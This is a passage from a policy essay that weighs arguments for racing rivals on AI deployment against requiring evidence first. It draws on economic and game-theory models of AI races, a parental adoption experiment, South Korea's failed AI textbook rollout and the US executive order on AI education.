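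### Whether evidence causes delay

Abiri disputes the second premise, that regulation slows innovation. Trials take time, but he argues that well-designed regulation often speeds innovation up, relying partly on the Porter hypothesis. Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that strict but flexible environmental standards push firms into innovations that repay some or all of the cost of complying. For example, a factory that has to cut its waste may find it was throwing away material it could have used or sold.

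The economists Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney answered in the same journal issue that firms already have every reason to look for such savings. They accepted that the savings sometimes occur, but estimated that these offset less than 2% of the cost of environmental rules. Later researchers split the hypothesis in two. There is good evidence for the weak version, that regulation prompts innovation in whatever the rule targets, but mixed evidence for the strong version, that regulated firms end up more competitive.

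Abiri overstates this evidence. He writes that a meta-analysis by Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb confirms that environmental rules "consistently drive innovation", but Cohen and Tubb found that results varied widely between studies, and that favourable results were more likely for whole regions or countries than for individual firms. Another review he cites, by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, concluded that the effects on competitiveness are generally small, which still counts against predictions that regulation will ruin an industry.

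Environmental standards also differ from a demand for evidence. A firm can find a cheaper way to meet an emissions limit, but inventiveness can't shorten the wait if the firm has to show that pupils still read better a year later.

Drug approval is a closer comparison. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for reviewers, in return for review deadlines. The median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before that law to about 9.9 months in the decade after a further reform in 2012. Companies still had to run trials, so much of the earlier delay came from a shortage of staff, which the government could fix without lowering the standard of evidence. But some of the extra speed involved weaker evidence. More than half of new approvals now use expedited programmes or special designations, and one of these programmes accepts indirect signs that a drug works,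 such as a shrinking tumour.

Abiri's other examples are uneven. He reports that firms in the British financial regulator's sandbox received authorisation 40% faster than usual, and that those that finished testing attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. In a more careful study, Giulio Cornelli and colleagues estimate the gain in funding at 15%. The larger figure probably reflects the selection of promising firms, and neither figure measures whether customers were better off. Abiri also presents a survey of investors as early data on AI regulation, although it covered digital assets, a category that includes cryptocurrencies. He concedes that badly designed rules do harm, citing an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs, with small banks bearing a disproportionate share.

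His evidence from China is more telling, because China is the rival named in the argument. Since 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, Ernie Bot, for about six months. Once the paperwork was standard, most leading models cleared the process within weeks. These reviews are largely about political content, so they are not a good model for testing medical tools. The government also softened its draft rules before adopting them, apparently to help the industry. Still, Chinese companies narrowed the gap with their American competitors, which did not have to pass a review before release, though they might have narrowed it faster without the requirement.

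The second premise is usually true, but queues and duplicate paperwork cause part of the delay, and competitive pressure is a good reason to cut those first.

### Adoption and national power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, offers the best support for the third premise in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding argues that a country's rise depends most on how widely it spreads a general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses across the whole economy, such as electricity or the computer. Many scholars have instead held that countries rise by inventing new technologies and dominating the industries that grow out of them.

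Ding's cases include the United States in the late nineteenth century, when Germany led in chemicals and European universities led in science. American firms spread machine tools and standardised manufacturing through many industries, helped by a large supply of engineers with ordinary, practical training. Another case is Japan in the late twentieth century, when Japanese companies did very well in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economy. It did not, Ding argues, because computing spread more widely through American industry.

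If AI follows this pattern, its use in hospitals, schools and small firms may matter more to national power than the next frontier model. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* similarly argues that the United States will not win merely because OpenAI's models beat DeepSeek's on benchmarks. This supplies the step that Krugman's critique showed was missing from the argument, since wide use of AI could strengthen the economy, which pays for military power in the long run.

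A country can accept Ding's argument and still test AI before adopting it. The process Ding describes takes decades, and the winner is the country that ends up using the technology widely and well. If AI takes 20 years to spread through medicine, a six-month trial takes up 2.5% of that time and delays only the tool being tested. AI may spread much faster than electricity did, which would make a six-month delay matter more. But a tool that hospitals buy, find unreliable and abandon does not help the technology spread, and the staff who had to deal with its failures will be slower to accept the next one.

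Trials can also help good tools spread. Suppose 1,000 hospitals are considering a program that reads scans. If nobody has published a sound trial, each has to find out for itself whether the program works, and the cautious ones will wait. One good trial would give all of them most of the answer. Shared technical standards helped the engineers in Ding's American case in a similar way, since a firm that knew a part would fit could order it from a supplier it had never dealt with.

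Defenders of fast adoption reasonably reply that people learn to use a technology by using it. Nurses and teachers who never use AI will not acquire the skills that Ding considers decisive. This is a good argument against waiting for perfect evidence, but it also supports early pilots, which build skills and produce evidence at the same time. On balance, Ding's thesis favours adoption that lasts, and it supports untested adoption only where a failure does little harm and people notice it quickly.

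Some conservatives make a related argument about trust. In *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, written for the Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2025) accepts that the United States must beat China but opposes a plan to block state AI laws without replacing them with federal standards. She writes that China's government can order people to use AI, while America's has to persuade them, and that "scale without trust fails to scale at all". She cites surveys in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States saw AI products as more beneficial than harmful, and in which 81% of respondents said they would trust AI more readily if laws governed its use.

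The argument is plausible, but these surveys are weak support for it. People often use products they say they distrust, and they do not always buy what they tell pollsters they will. The difference between the two countries may be due more to economic optimism, or to caution about criticising official policy, than to any law. China's power to compel adoption would not by itself explain why people there think well of AI. The surveys also included no questions about trials before deployment, which are only one of the things a law might require.

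A better reason to connect trust with testing is that patients who trust a bad tool are worse off than patients who refuse it, so a country needs trust to depend on whether the tools work. Just Security describes how, in the 1930s, the Rural Electrification Administration, the American agency that brought power to the countryside, held events where farm families could see that electricity and refrigerators were safe and useful. Such a demonstration gives people good reason to trust an appliance only if the appliance is safe.

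### What testing protects

The fourth premise compares the loss from delay with the harm that testing prevents. Its proponents tend to treat the loss as a matter of national security and the harm as a matter of consumer protection. Abiri objects that hasty deployment also endangers security. He expects AI-generated disinformation and cyberattacks in the near term, easier access to biological weapons after that, and eventually AI systems that people cannot control. Some of these predictions are contestable, but he is right that a failure can weaken a country's position against its rivals.

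Cybersecurity shows how the comparison can go either way. Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, on the Firefox web browser. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model built working attacks on six versions, for about $1,000 each, by studying repairs that had not yet reached users. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six or seven months in this field, so whoever has the strongest closed model gets about half a year before similar abilities are free to download. This short lead is valuable, contrary to Abiri's suggestion that temporary advantages are worth little. But it only helps if defenders use the time to repair software, and the evidence from testing the new model adds to the lead's value because defenders need it to know what attacks to prepare for.

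The fifth premise is the promise to fix problems later. It fits badly with the rest of the argument, because Arbel and Tokson are probably right that competition in AI has no end point. If rivalry with China justifies postponing a safety requirement this year, it will justify postponing it next year too, especially if the gap is still three months. Dorsey compares the hands-off approach to Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for most of what their users post. She blames the law for leaving social media companies unaccountable, and it is still in force three decades later.

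Requirements can be hard to remove too. A regulator that requires a test has little reason to admit that it is no longer useful, and firms that have already paid for it may want their competitors to pay as well. An expiry date guards against both problems. For example, a health ministry could authorise a tool for one year on limited evidence and let the authorisation lapse unless the vendor produces results. The ministry would still have to resist pressure to renew it without those results, and the vendor would probably argue that a lapse would leave the country behind China.

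### Where the argument is strongest

The argument depends most on the fourth of its five premises, that delay does more harm than the test prevents. Someone can believe that AI is vital to national power, that tests take time and that delay does harm, and still want the test because it prevents greater harm. Few of the speeches about winning the race include an estimate of either harm.

The third premise varies most by sector. If an army fields a drone a year late, its soldiers may face an enemy that already has one. If a hospital waits a year for a diagnostic program, its patients may suffer, but the effect on the balance of power comes through the nation's health and productivity and is hard to detect. A program that teaches seven-year-olds to read cannot affect the workforce for about a decade, so spending one school year testing whether it works gives a country's rivals very little advantage.

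## Why rivals can lower their standards together

A government that skips a test to get ahead of a rival usually assumes that the rival will carry on as before. But the rival can make the same calculation. If both countries skip the test, neither gets ahead, and both are using an untested tool. The title of Abiri's paper, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, fits this outcome.

### Two countries and one test

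In the earlier example, a ministry's AI tool has a 60% chance of working, with a benefit of 10 if it works and a loss of 20 if it fails. Testing first is worth 5. Deploying now is worth −2, plus whatever the country gains by being early. A rival country may face the same choice. If only one of them skips the test and its tool works, that country gains 15 in national standing and the other loses 15. The tool works 60% of the time, so the expected gain and loss are both 9. If both countries make the same choice, neither gains any standing.

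The first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

| | B tests | B skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 5, 5 | −4, 7 |
| **A skips the test** | 7, −4 | −2, −2 |

Whatever B does, Country A does better by skipping testing. It gets 7 instead of 5 if B tests, and −2 instead of −4 if B skips. The same is true of B, so both skip and get −2, although both would have got 5 if they had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each government calculated correctly, but because both skipped, neither gets the advantage that made skipping attractive, and both suffer the harm from failed tools.

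The dilemma exists only when national standing is worth a lot. If the advantage were 10 instead of 15, skipping alone would be worth 4, and each country would do better by testing, regardless of what the other did.

### When one side can see the other testing

In the table, A gains 2 by skipping tests even if it can see that B is testing. Seeing what the other does helps if the countries face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose B tests each new tool for as long as it sees A testing, and stops for good once A stops. A then gains 2 once by skipping, and loses 7 in every later round. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) makes the general point that such problems are easier to solve when the parties meet again, because each can reward or punish what the other did last time. That works only if each can find out what the other did.

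Letting countries observe each other's trials also helps when falling behind hurts more than getting ahead helps. Suppose skipping alone is worth only 4, while the country that tests alone still gets −4. Each country now prefers to test if the other tests (5 against 4) and to skip if the other skips (−2 against −4). This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. A government that has to guess should test only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival is testing. Two governments that would both rather test can therefore both skip because each suspects the other will, unless they can observe each other's trials.

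*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate if the others do, once the chance of catastrophe is high enough. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a 10% chance is enough. Some company leaders have expressed preferences of this kind. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

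*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes that exchange and models two firms that can each stop developing a dangerous technology. If a firm takes too long to notice that its rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. Faster detection does not always help, because each firm may then wait for the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), finds that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their most capable systems for a while. Testing would face the same problem if a country learned only a year later that its rival had dropped a trial.

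Some experimental evidence suggests that people match a rival's risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played competing technology companies in pairs. In each round, players chose safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more, but it raised a player's chance of losing all earnings after winning or tying the race. Players were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and there were signs that falling behind had the same effect. These findings are exploratory, and the data supported neither of the two hypotheses registered in advance. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one.

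### The race to the precipice

The best-known model of this problem comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The model has these parts:

- **Capability:** each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ.
- **Safety:** each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
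- **Winning:** the team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds its AI first.
- **Outcome:** the winner's AI succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth 1 to the winner. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.
- **Enmity:** a team gets 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The value of μ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 2, the most capable team possible starts 2 points ahead of the least capable, and a team gains 1 point by abandoning all precautions.

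Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its safety level alone. They first assumed that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *se*. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, so safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases.

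If every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level, *s*, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then roughly its chance of succeeding without a disaster. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity, or how much less it values a rival's success than its own. Overtaking stops being worthwhile once the leader lowers its safety to Δ/*e*. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.3 points ahead would accept a 70% risk of disaster to keep its lead.

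In the third case, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take more risks. The table shows the probability of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
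| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These figures follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. The most dependable result is that lower enmity never raises the risk.

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but not always. If each team knows only its own capability, *e* is 0.5 and μ is 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, finds that more competitors raise the risk for a different reason. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety.

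In the model, teams are always safest when they know nothing about each other's capabilities or their own, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when both μ and enmity are low. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended the model to contests between two states in which luck plays a part. They found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads largely decide who wins. States cut corners when they learn that they are close, but have less reason to do so when they learn that one is far ahead.

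Secrecy can also be dangerous, because it can lead a country to overestimate its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that in the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. It had 40 such missiles by 1961, when the Soviet Union had four, and more than 1,000 by 1965.

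Governments that want to avoid a race to the bottom have more to gain from sharing their testing records than from comparing the capabilities of their AI systems. Published benchmark scores can show two countries that they are nearly equal in capability, which tempts both to hurry in these game-theory models. If a country publishes a trial, its rival can see that it is still testing. That gives the rival a reason to keep testing too in a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best to cooperate if the other does.

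### Why the model fits hospitals and schools badly

In the model, the fastest team takes the only prize, but a country whose hospitals adopt a diagnostic program a year after another country's still gets nearly all the benefit. Enmity (*e* in the model) is also close to zero in most of medicine, where one country's progress rarely harms another. When *e* is near zero and teams know one another's capabilities, the risk of disaster in the model is almost zero.

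The harm also differs from that in the model, where a disaster hurts every team equally, whoever caused it. If a badly tested program misreads scans in one country, the harm falls mostly on patients there, so a rival government has little reason to change its own standards.

The model also makes each unit of safety cost one unit of speed, whereas a good clinical trial can help a tool spread.

Perhaps the most important difference is that each team in Armstrong's model knows exactly how safe its AI is, and so knows what danger it is accepting. Hospitals and schools usually do not know how safe an AI is, which is why they need trials. Officials who require less evidence may accept a danger without knowing how large it is. The model fits frontier AI developers and some weapons programmes better, because a lead may matter more there and the effects of a failure could cross borders.

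### Parents who buy what they would ban

Families can fall into a similar trap. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with parents of teenagers aged 13 to 18. In the main experiment, 993 American parents stated the most they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's education. They gave a separate amount for each of four cases, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI.

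To give parents a reason to answer honestly, the researchers selected one parent in a hundred and drew a cash bonus at random. The parent received the subscription if their stated price was higher than the bonus, and the cash otherwise. The researchers used the parent's answer for the case closest to teenagers' actual use of AI.

On average, parents offered $1.83 more for every ten-percentage-point rise in the share of other teenagers using AI. As that share rose from 20% to 80%, the average offer rose by about $11, or more than 60%.

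All the parents read that AI helps students with writing and language tasks while they use it. About half also read about a field experiment in which high school students who had used GPT scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning once they no longer had it. On average, parents who read this warning thought AI harmed thinking skills, while the others still thought it helped. Yet the warning lowered the price parents would pay by only 36 cents, from about $23, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. It raised the share who would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI from 44% to 57%.

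In a second experiment, with 999 parents from the United States, Britain and Canada, the researchers did not mention the short-term benefits, and the warning had more effect. It lowered the average price by $4.22, or almost a fifth. So evidence of harm can reduce demand, but it may do less when people have just heard about the advantages they could miss. Speeches about winning the AI race remind people of such advantages, though the experiments did not test the effect of these speeches.

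Two smaller experiments, with 200 and 674 parents, give little support to another possible explanation, that parents took other families' use of AI as a sign that it works well. Higher use among other teenagers did not detectably change parents' support for a ban or, in the larger experiment, their rating of the product. When the researchers asked parents who favoured a ban why they let their own child use AI, only 20% gave an answer about keeping up with others, though this was the most common kind of answer.

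The evidence has some weaknesses. About half of the people recruited for the two main experiments failed a question about how the payment worked and could not continue. Each parent also priced all four cases, which may have encouraged them to give rising numbers. Still, the choices involved real money, and the second experiment reproduced the effect of other teenagers' use. The journal PNAS has since published the work as *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*.

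*Social Pressure Drives Parents to Adopt AI that May Harm Students* (2025), a research brief from the University of Chicago's BFI, extends the finding to a "global rat race" among firms and countries, but has no data on countries. The comparison is loose because teenagers compete for grades and university places, where one student can rise in rank only if another falls, while governments can commission their own trials and answer to voters who bear the harm. The experiments do show that people can believe a warning, buy the product anyway and want a rule that binds everyone.

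The result is more useful for policy within a country than between countries. A school or a government can set a common rule for all its pupils, but no authority can impose one on both the United States and China. American parents feel pressure mostly from the choices of other American families, so a common requirement for evidence could relieve much of it whatever China did.

The same reasoning applies to companies. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* suggests that drug companies, which also profit from speed, most likely do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market pressure make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products. For example, if every company must run a trial to sell a drug, no company can get ahead by skipping it.

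### When a rival's haste does no harm

Countries are in a prisoner's dilemma only if each loses when the other gets ahead, and often a country loses nothing when its rival does. Suppose deploying early brings a country a benefit of 2 and does not harm its rival. Skipping the test is then worth −0.8 and testing is worth 5, whatever the rival does. The country should therefore test even if it is certain its rival will not.

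The ministry may even gain from its rival's haste. If hospitals abroad adopt a tool without a trial, others can learn from their experience. If the ministry could learn everything its own test would have shown, it would save the cost of the test and get 6 instead of 5. In practice the saving would be smaller, because the rival may hide its failures, and a tool can perform differently with other patients and medical records.

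Some analysts think this view of national competition is complacent. The American think tank ITIF (2011) attacked Krugman's 1994 essay and argued that a country that refuses to believe it is in a race is sure to lose. It cited its own ranking, which put the United States last of 40 countries and regions for improvement in innovation competitiveness over the previous decade. But one of them has to come last even if all of them are better off. The other countries' faster improvement may be a good reason to copy them, but it does not show that Americans lost what the others gained.

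## Schools: AI textbooks in South Korea and chatbots in the United States

Schools can teach pupils about AI, such as how a language model works and why it makes up facts, or they can use AI to teach other subjects, for example by having pupils practise fractions with an AI tutor. A school can do either without the other, so a teacher can explain what chatbots get wrong without using one in class.

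The competitiveness argument applies directly to lessons about AI, because a country that wants more people who can build AI and use it well has good reason to teach the subject. It does not need a large trial first, since a poor course wastes only some hours of school time and a ministry can rewrite it. The argument supports teaching with AI only if pupils learn more from AI tools or gain skills from using them that employers will want. The claim about skills is plausible for a 17-year-old on a programming course, who will use similar tools at work within a few years. It is much weaker for a nine-year-old practising fractions, because nobody can yet describe the tools that child will use at work in the late 2030s.

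### South Korea's plan

In June 2023, South Korea's Ministry of Education published a plan for AI digital textbooks, *AI 디지털교과서 추진방안(안)* (2023). Each textbook would assess what a pupil knew, recommend suitable material and include an AI tutor. Teachers would get an AI assistant for planning lessons and a dashboard showing each pupil's progress. Schools would start in March 2025 with mathematics, English, computing and, for special education, Korean. By 2028 there would be 96 books, covering subjects such as science and history. The ministry left out the first two years of primary school and subjects such as music and art.

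The ministry gave mainly domestic reasons. It argued that a teacher with dozens of pupils ends up teaching to the average, and that AI could give each child something closer to a private tutor. Teachers would then have more time for discussion, projects and emotional support. The ministry also hoped that better public schooling would reduce what families spend on private tuition, and so narrow the gap between richer and poorer pupils.

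Competition with other countries was at most a secondary reason. The plan presents digital teaching in the United States, Australia, Singapore, Japan and Estonia as examples rather than threats. It quotes a British education secretary who called South Korea an AI power that Britain could learn from, and it urges South Korea to take the lead in introducing AI textbooks. *AI 디지털교과서 검정 체제 개선 및 개발 확산 지원 연구 보고서* (윤, 박 and colleagues, 2023), a study that the ministry commissioned, describes the aim as being the first in the world to introduce them throughout public education. National prestige clearly mattered, but the plan contains no warning that South Korea would lose to a rival if it waited.

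The case is therefore much better evidence about what happens when a government sets a national rollout date before testing the product. Race framing also encourages governments to do this, but the case is weak evidence about race framing itself.

### How the deadline changed the review

The ministry's timetable left little time for each step:

- **August 2023:** the ministry issues guidelines and invites publishers to submit textbooks.
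- **May 2024:** publishers finish development.
- **August 2024:** reviewers announce which textbooks have passed.
- **September and October 2024:** schools choose their textbooks.
- **September 2024 to February 2025:** teachers check the textbooks in schools.
- **March 2025:** lessons begin.

Schools therefore had to choose their textbooks about four months before the classroom check ended. The check covered whether the software was stable and whether teachers could plan lessons with it. It was not designed to measure whether pupils learned more.

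Kang Kyung-sook, a member of South Korea's National Assembly, told the news site Rest of World that printed textbooks usually get 18 months for development, nine for review and six for preparation. By Kang's count, the AI textbooks got 12, three and three.

To save time, officials looked for review steps to shorten or drop. 윤 and colleagues proposed that the same reviewers do the preliminary content check and the main review together, and that publishers submit reports on their own checks. Lawyers advised that reviewers could consult these reports but not substitute them for the official check, and the ministry adopted this weaker version. The ministry suggested skipping the inspection of sample copies. The researchers thought this acceptable because the later check in schools could catch remaining errors, but they worried that the shorter schedule left too little time for review.

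Each of these changes is defensible, and some probably removed duplicate work. But the researchers justified dropping an early check by pointing to a later one, which was also short. In a survey of 34 people from publishers and the review profession, publishers welcomed the self-checks, while subject experts warned against neglecting content review. Publishers also questioned how much a review could establish before the AI had data from pupils. They had a point, because reviewers cannot judge how well software adapts to pupils just by reading it, as they would a printed book. Pupils have to use it first, which is a reason to run a pilot.

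The ministry tried an earlier generation of digital textbooks, without AI tutors, in 296 schools between 2014 and 2017 and extended them to ordinary schools in 2018. By its own figures, only 13.1% of pupils in the upper years of primary school, 15.2% in middle school and 8.7% in high school opened the textbook software in 2022. The ministry concluded that the old books were too much like the printed ones and did not adapt to the pupil. This was a reasonable diagnosis, but the low use was also a warning that schools may ignore software that a ministry supplies.

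The ministry planned to collect most of its evidence on the AI textbooks after deployment. About 880 teachers would monitor the books in use, and researchers would run yearly studies and longer ones lasting three, five and ten years. A staggered rollout would have made these plans more useful.

### What the auditors found

In February 2025 the National Assembly asked the state auditor to investigate, and the auditor published its findings that December. According to Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection*, the ministry decided on the 2025 start in seven internal meetings. It later held 22 meetings with outsiders, but did not ask pupils, parents or teachers whether or when to introduce the textbooks, or whether to make them compulsory. It did not pilot the textbooks. It invited submissions in August 2023 but did not supply key technical specifications until December, so publishers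 had to redesign systems they had already begun, with about five months left before the planned deadline.

The ministry had intended to require every school to use the textbooks. As opposition grew, it decided in January 2025, two months before lessons began, to let schools choose. About a third adopted the books.

The auditors then found that from March to the end of May 2025, on average, 8.1% of pupils in those schools used the textbooks on more than ten days and 60% never logged in. In first-year high school English classes, 72.8% never logged in. Since most schools had not adopted the textbooks, regular users were probably 2% or 3% of all pupils in the relevant grades.

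The auditors also surveyed 513 teachers of English and mathematics. Of these, 85.5% had never used the textbooks or had stopped using them, and in high schools only 5.4% were still using them. The most common reason for not using them, given by 53%, was that they were little more than a digital copy of the printed book. The ministry had made the same complaint about the previous generation of digital textbooks.

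These figures show that the rollout failed, but not that the textbooks taught badly, because nobody measured what pupils learned. The political dispute may also have reduced use, since teachers had little reason to redesign their lessons around a product that might soon lose its funding. Financial News' *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes"* (2025) reports a survey by the textbook industry in which more than 75% of teachers who actively used the books found them useful. The survey is weak evidence of the books' value to a typical class, because teachers who found them useless had mostly stopped using them.

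A pilot in a few hundred schools during 2025 would probably have revealed the lack of use at little cost, because the auditors needed only three months of login records to see it. The pilot would have delayed the national start by about a year. The ministry could also have used it to compare pupils' test results with those in similar schools. The auditors asked the ministry to run pilots before introducing new types of textbook.

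### The cost of reversing course

South Korea's AI textbook deployment was hard to reverse, even though schools can stop using a computer program overnight, because it required large investments beforehand. *AI textbook project backed by 1.4 trillion won in public funds* (Hong, 2026) reports that auditors found preparations cost the public 1.41 trillion won, or about $900 million, between 2023 and 2025. Publishers say they invested another 800 billion won. The ministry had expected subscriptions to cost 2.8 trillion won more over the four years to 2028, and had not consulted regional education authorities before telling them to pay.

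On 4 August 2025 the National Assembly reclassified the AI textbooks as supplementary material, so schools no longer had to use them and the books lost the funding that came with textbook status. *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (Choi, 2025) recounts that the Assembly had passed a similar bill in 2024, before any class had used the books, but the acting president vetoed it. The login figures were therefore not the Assembly's main reason. The textbooks were a flagship policy of President Yoon Suk Yeol, and the rival party passed the final bill without his party's support. Neither the decision to introduce the textbooks nor the decision to demote them was based on evidence about learning.

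The share of schools using the textbooks fell from 37% in the first semester to 19% in September, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Abandons AI Textbooks After Four-Month Trial*. Several publishers cut staff, and one left the business. In November 2025 publishers filed a constitutional complaint, but they do not expect a ruling for at least two years. On 23 June 2026, more than ten of them sued the ministry for about 200 billion won in damages. They argue that they invested because the government had promised them a market.

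The lawsuit shows how a national mandate makes it expensive for a government to act on bad results. If the ministry had promised only a pilot, with a larger contract for the books that did well, publishers would have hired fewer people and had a weaker claim when the policy changed. Some publishers might also have declined to take part, which is a disadvantage of pilots for products that are expensive to develop. A government can reduce this problem by paying to develop the pilot version.

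Japan has similar economic reasons to want an AI-literate workforce but is moving more slowly. According to *学力等への効果・影響、諸外国の動向について* (2026), its education ministry, MEXT, has studied the effects of digital textbooks every year since introducing them in 2019, and is preparing for official textbooks in digital form in 2030. Much of this research consists of trial lessons and surveys, which are weaker evidence than randomised trials, so taking more time has not necessarily led to better tests. A proposal in another MEXT document would allow only functions whose outputs the publisher can explain with certainty and reviewers can check. Few chatbots could meet that standard, because nobody can list in advance everything a chatbot might tell a pupil.

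South Korea's ministry has since turned to teaching about AI. In August 2026, it announced that teachers would write textbooks for 16 AI-related courses, for use from March 2028 (*인공지능(AI) 교과, 교원이 주도하여 교육자료부터 인정교과서까지 만든다*, 2026). These courses serve the workforce aim more directly than an AI tutor for English grammar does.

### The American order on AI education

In the United States, the competitiveness argument was explicit. On 23 April 2025, three months before the AI Action Plan, President Trump signed Executive Order 14277, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (2025). The reason given in its opening is to ensure that the country "remains a global leader in this technological revolution". The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances AI Education for American Youth* (2025), describes this more strongly as maintaining "America's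 global dominance".

The order says young people need the skills to use and create AI, and it sets up a national AI competition for students and teachers. It also says teachers should be able to "utilize AI in their classrooms to improve educational outcomes". The need for workers with AI skills does not show that AI improves lessons in other subjects, and the order cites no evidence that it does.

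Several of the order's instructions promoted AI tools directly. It gave the Education Secretary 90 days to issue guidance on spending federal grants on AI-based teaching materials and tutoring, and 120 days to start giving priority to AI in certain teacher-training grants. The order also told the National Science Foundation to prioritise research on AI in education, but it did not require schools to wait for that research or make any purchase depend on a trial. Its stated policy was the "appropriate integration" of AI into education, but it did not define "appropriate".

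The order left existing evidence rules in place. The main federal law on schools, the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, recognises four tiers of evidence for a teaching programme:

1. **Strong:** a well-run randomised experiment found that the programme helped pupils.
2. **Moderate:** a well-run study found a benefit by comparing similar groups, though nobody assigned pupils to them at random.
3. **Promising:** a study found a correlation between the programme and better results, after statistical adjustment for differences between pupils.
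4. **Rationale:** earlier research gives reason to expect a benefit, and someone is studying the programme's effects.

These tiers are a better standard of evidence than most AI products face, because they specify what kind of study counts. But they apply to only part of school spending. Programmes paid for with federal money set aside to improve struggling schools must meet one of the first three tiers. A district that buys a chatbot from its own budget does not have to show any evidence under this law. One good study can also be enough, and the law has no special rule for products whose vendors replace the underlying model every few months.

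The federal government also cut back the Institute of Education Sciences, the Education Department's research arm and the office best placed to supply the evidence. The institute pays for trials in schools and runs the What Works Clearinghouse, which judges whether studies of teaching programmes are sound. In February 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team then associated with Elon Musk, cancelled 89 of the institute's contracts, which the team valued at $881 million. Layoffs in March left the institute with about a tenth of its staff.

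The administration defended these cuts as savings, not as a way to adopt AI faster, so they are not an example of competitiveness framing. But when the President asked schools in April to use more AI and called for research on it, the government had just lost most of its capacity to evaluate teaching programmes. The legal tiers were unchanged, but a small district had less help finding out which tier a product reached.

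### What trials show about learning

The best-known trial of AI in schools gave reason for caution. In the autumn of 2023, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested three kinds of help with mathematics practice on nearly 1,000 high school students in Türkiye. One group used a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, another used a version that withheld the answers and gave hints written with teachers' input, and a third had only books and notes. The students then took an exam without any help.

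During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutoring version scored 127% higher. On the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, probably because many had asked the chatbot for answers and so practised less. Students who had used the tutoring version scored about the same as those who had practised without AI. Many of the parents in the experiments described earlier had read about a finding like this.

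This early result came from four sessions with a 2023 model, and later studies are more mixed. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University updated their March evidence review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*. They found 52 studies that could separate the effect of generative AI from other causes, up from 20 in March. The table shows some of the trials they describe, including two relevant to South Korea's promise of textbooks that adapt to each pupil.

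| Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American high school students | Interactive AI tool or digital textbook | AI group did better at once and several days later |
| 770 Taiwanese high school students | Same AI tutor, with exercises in an adaptive or a fixed order | Adaptive order led to better performance |
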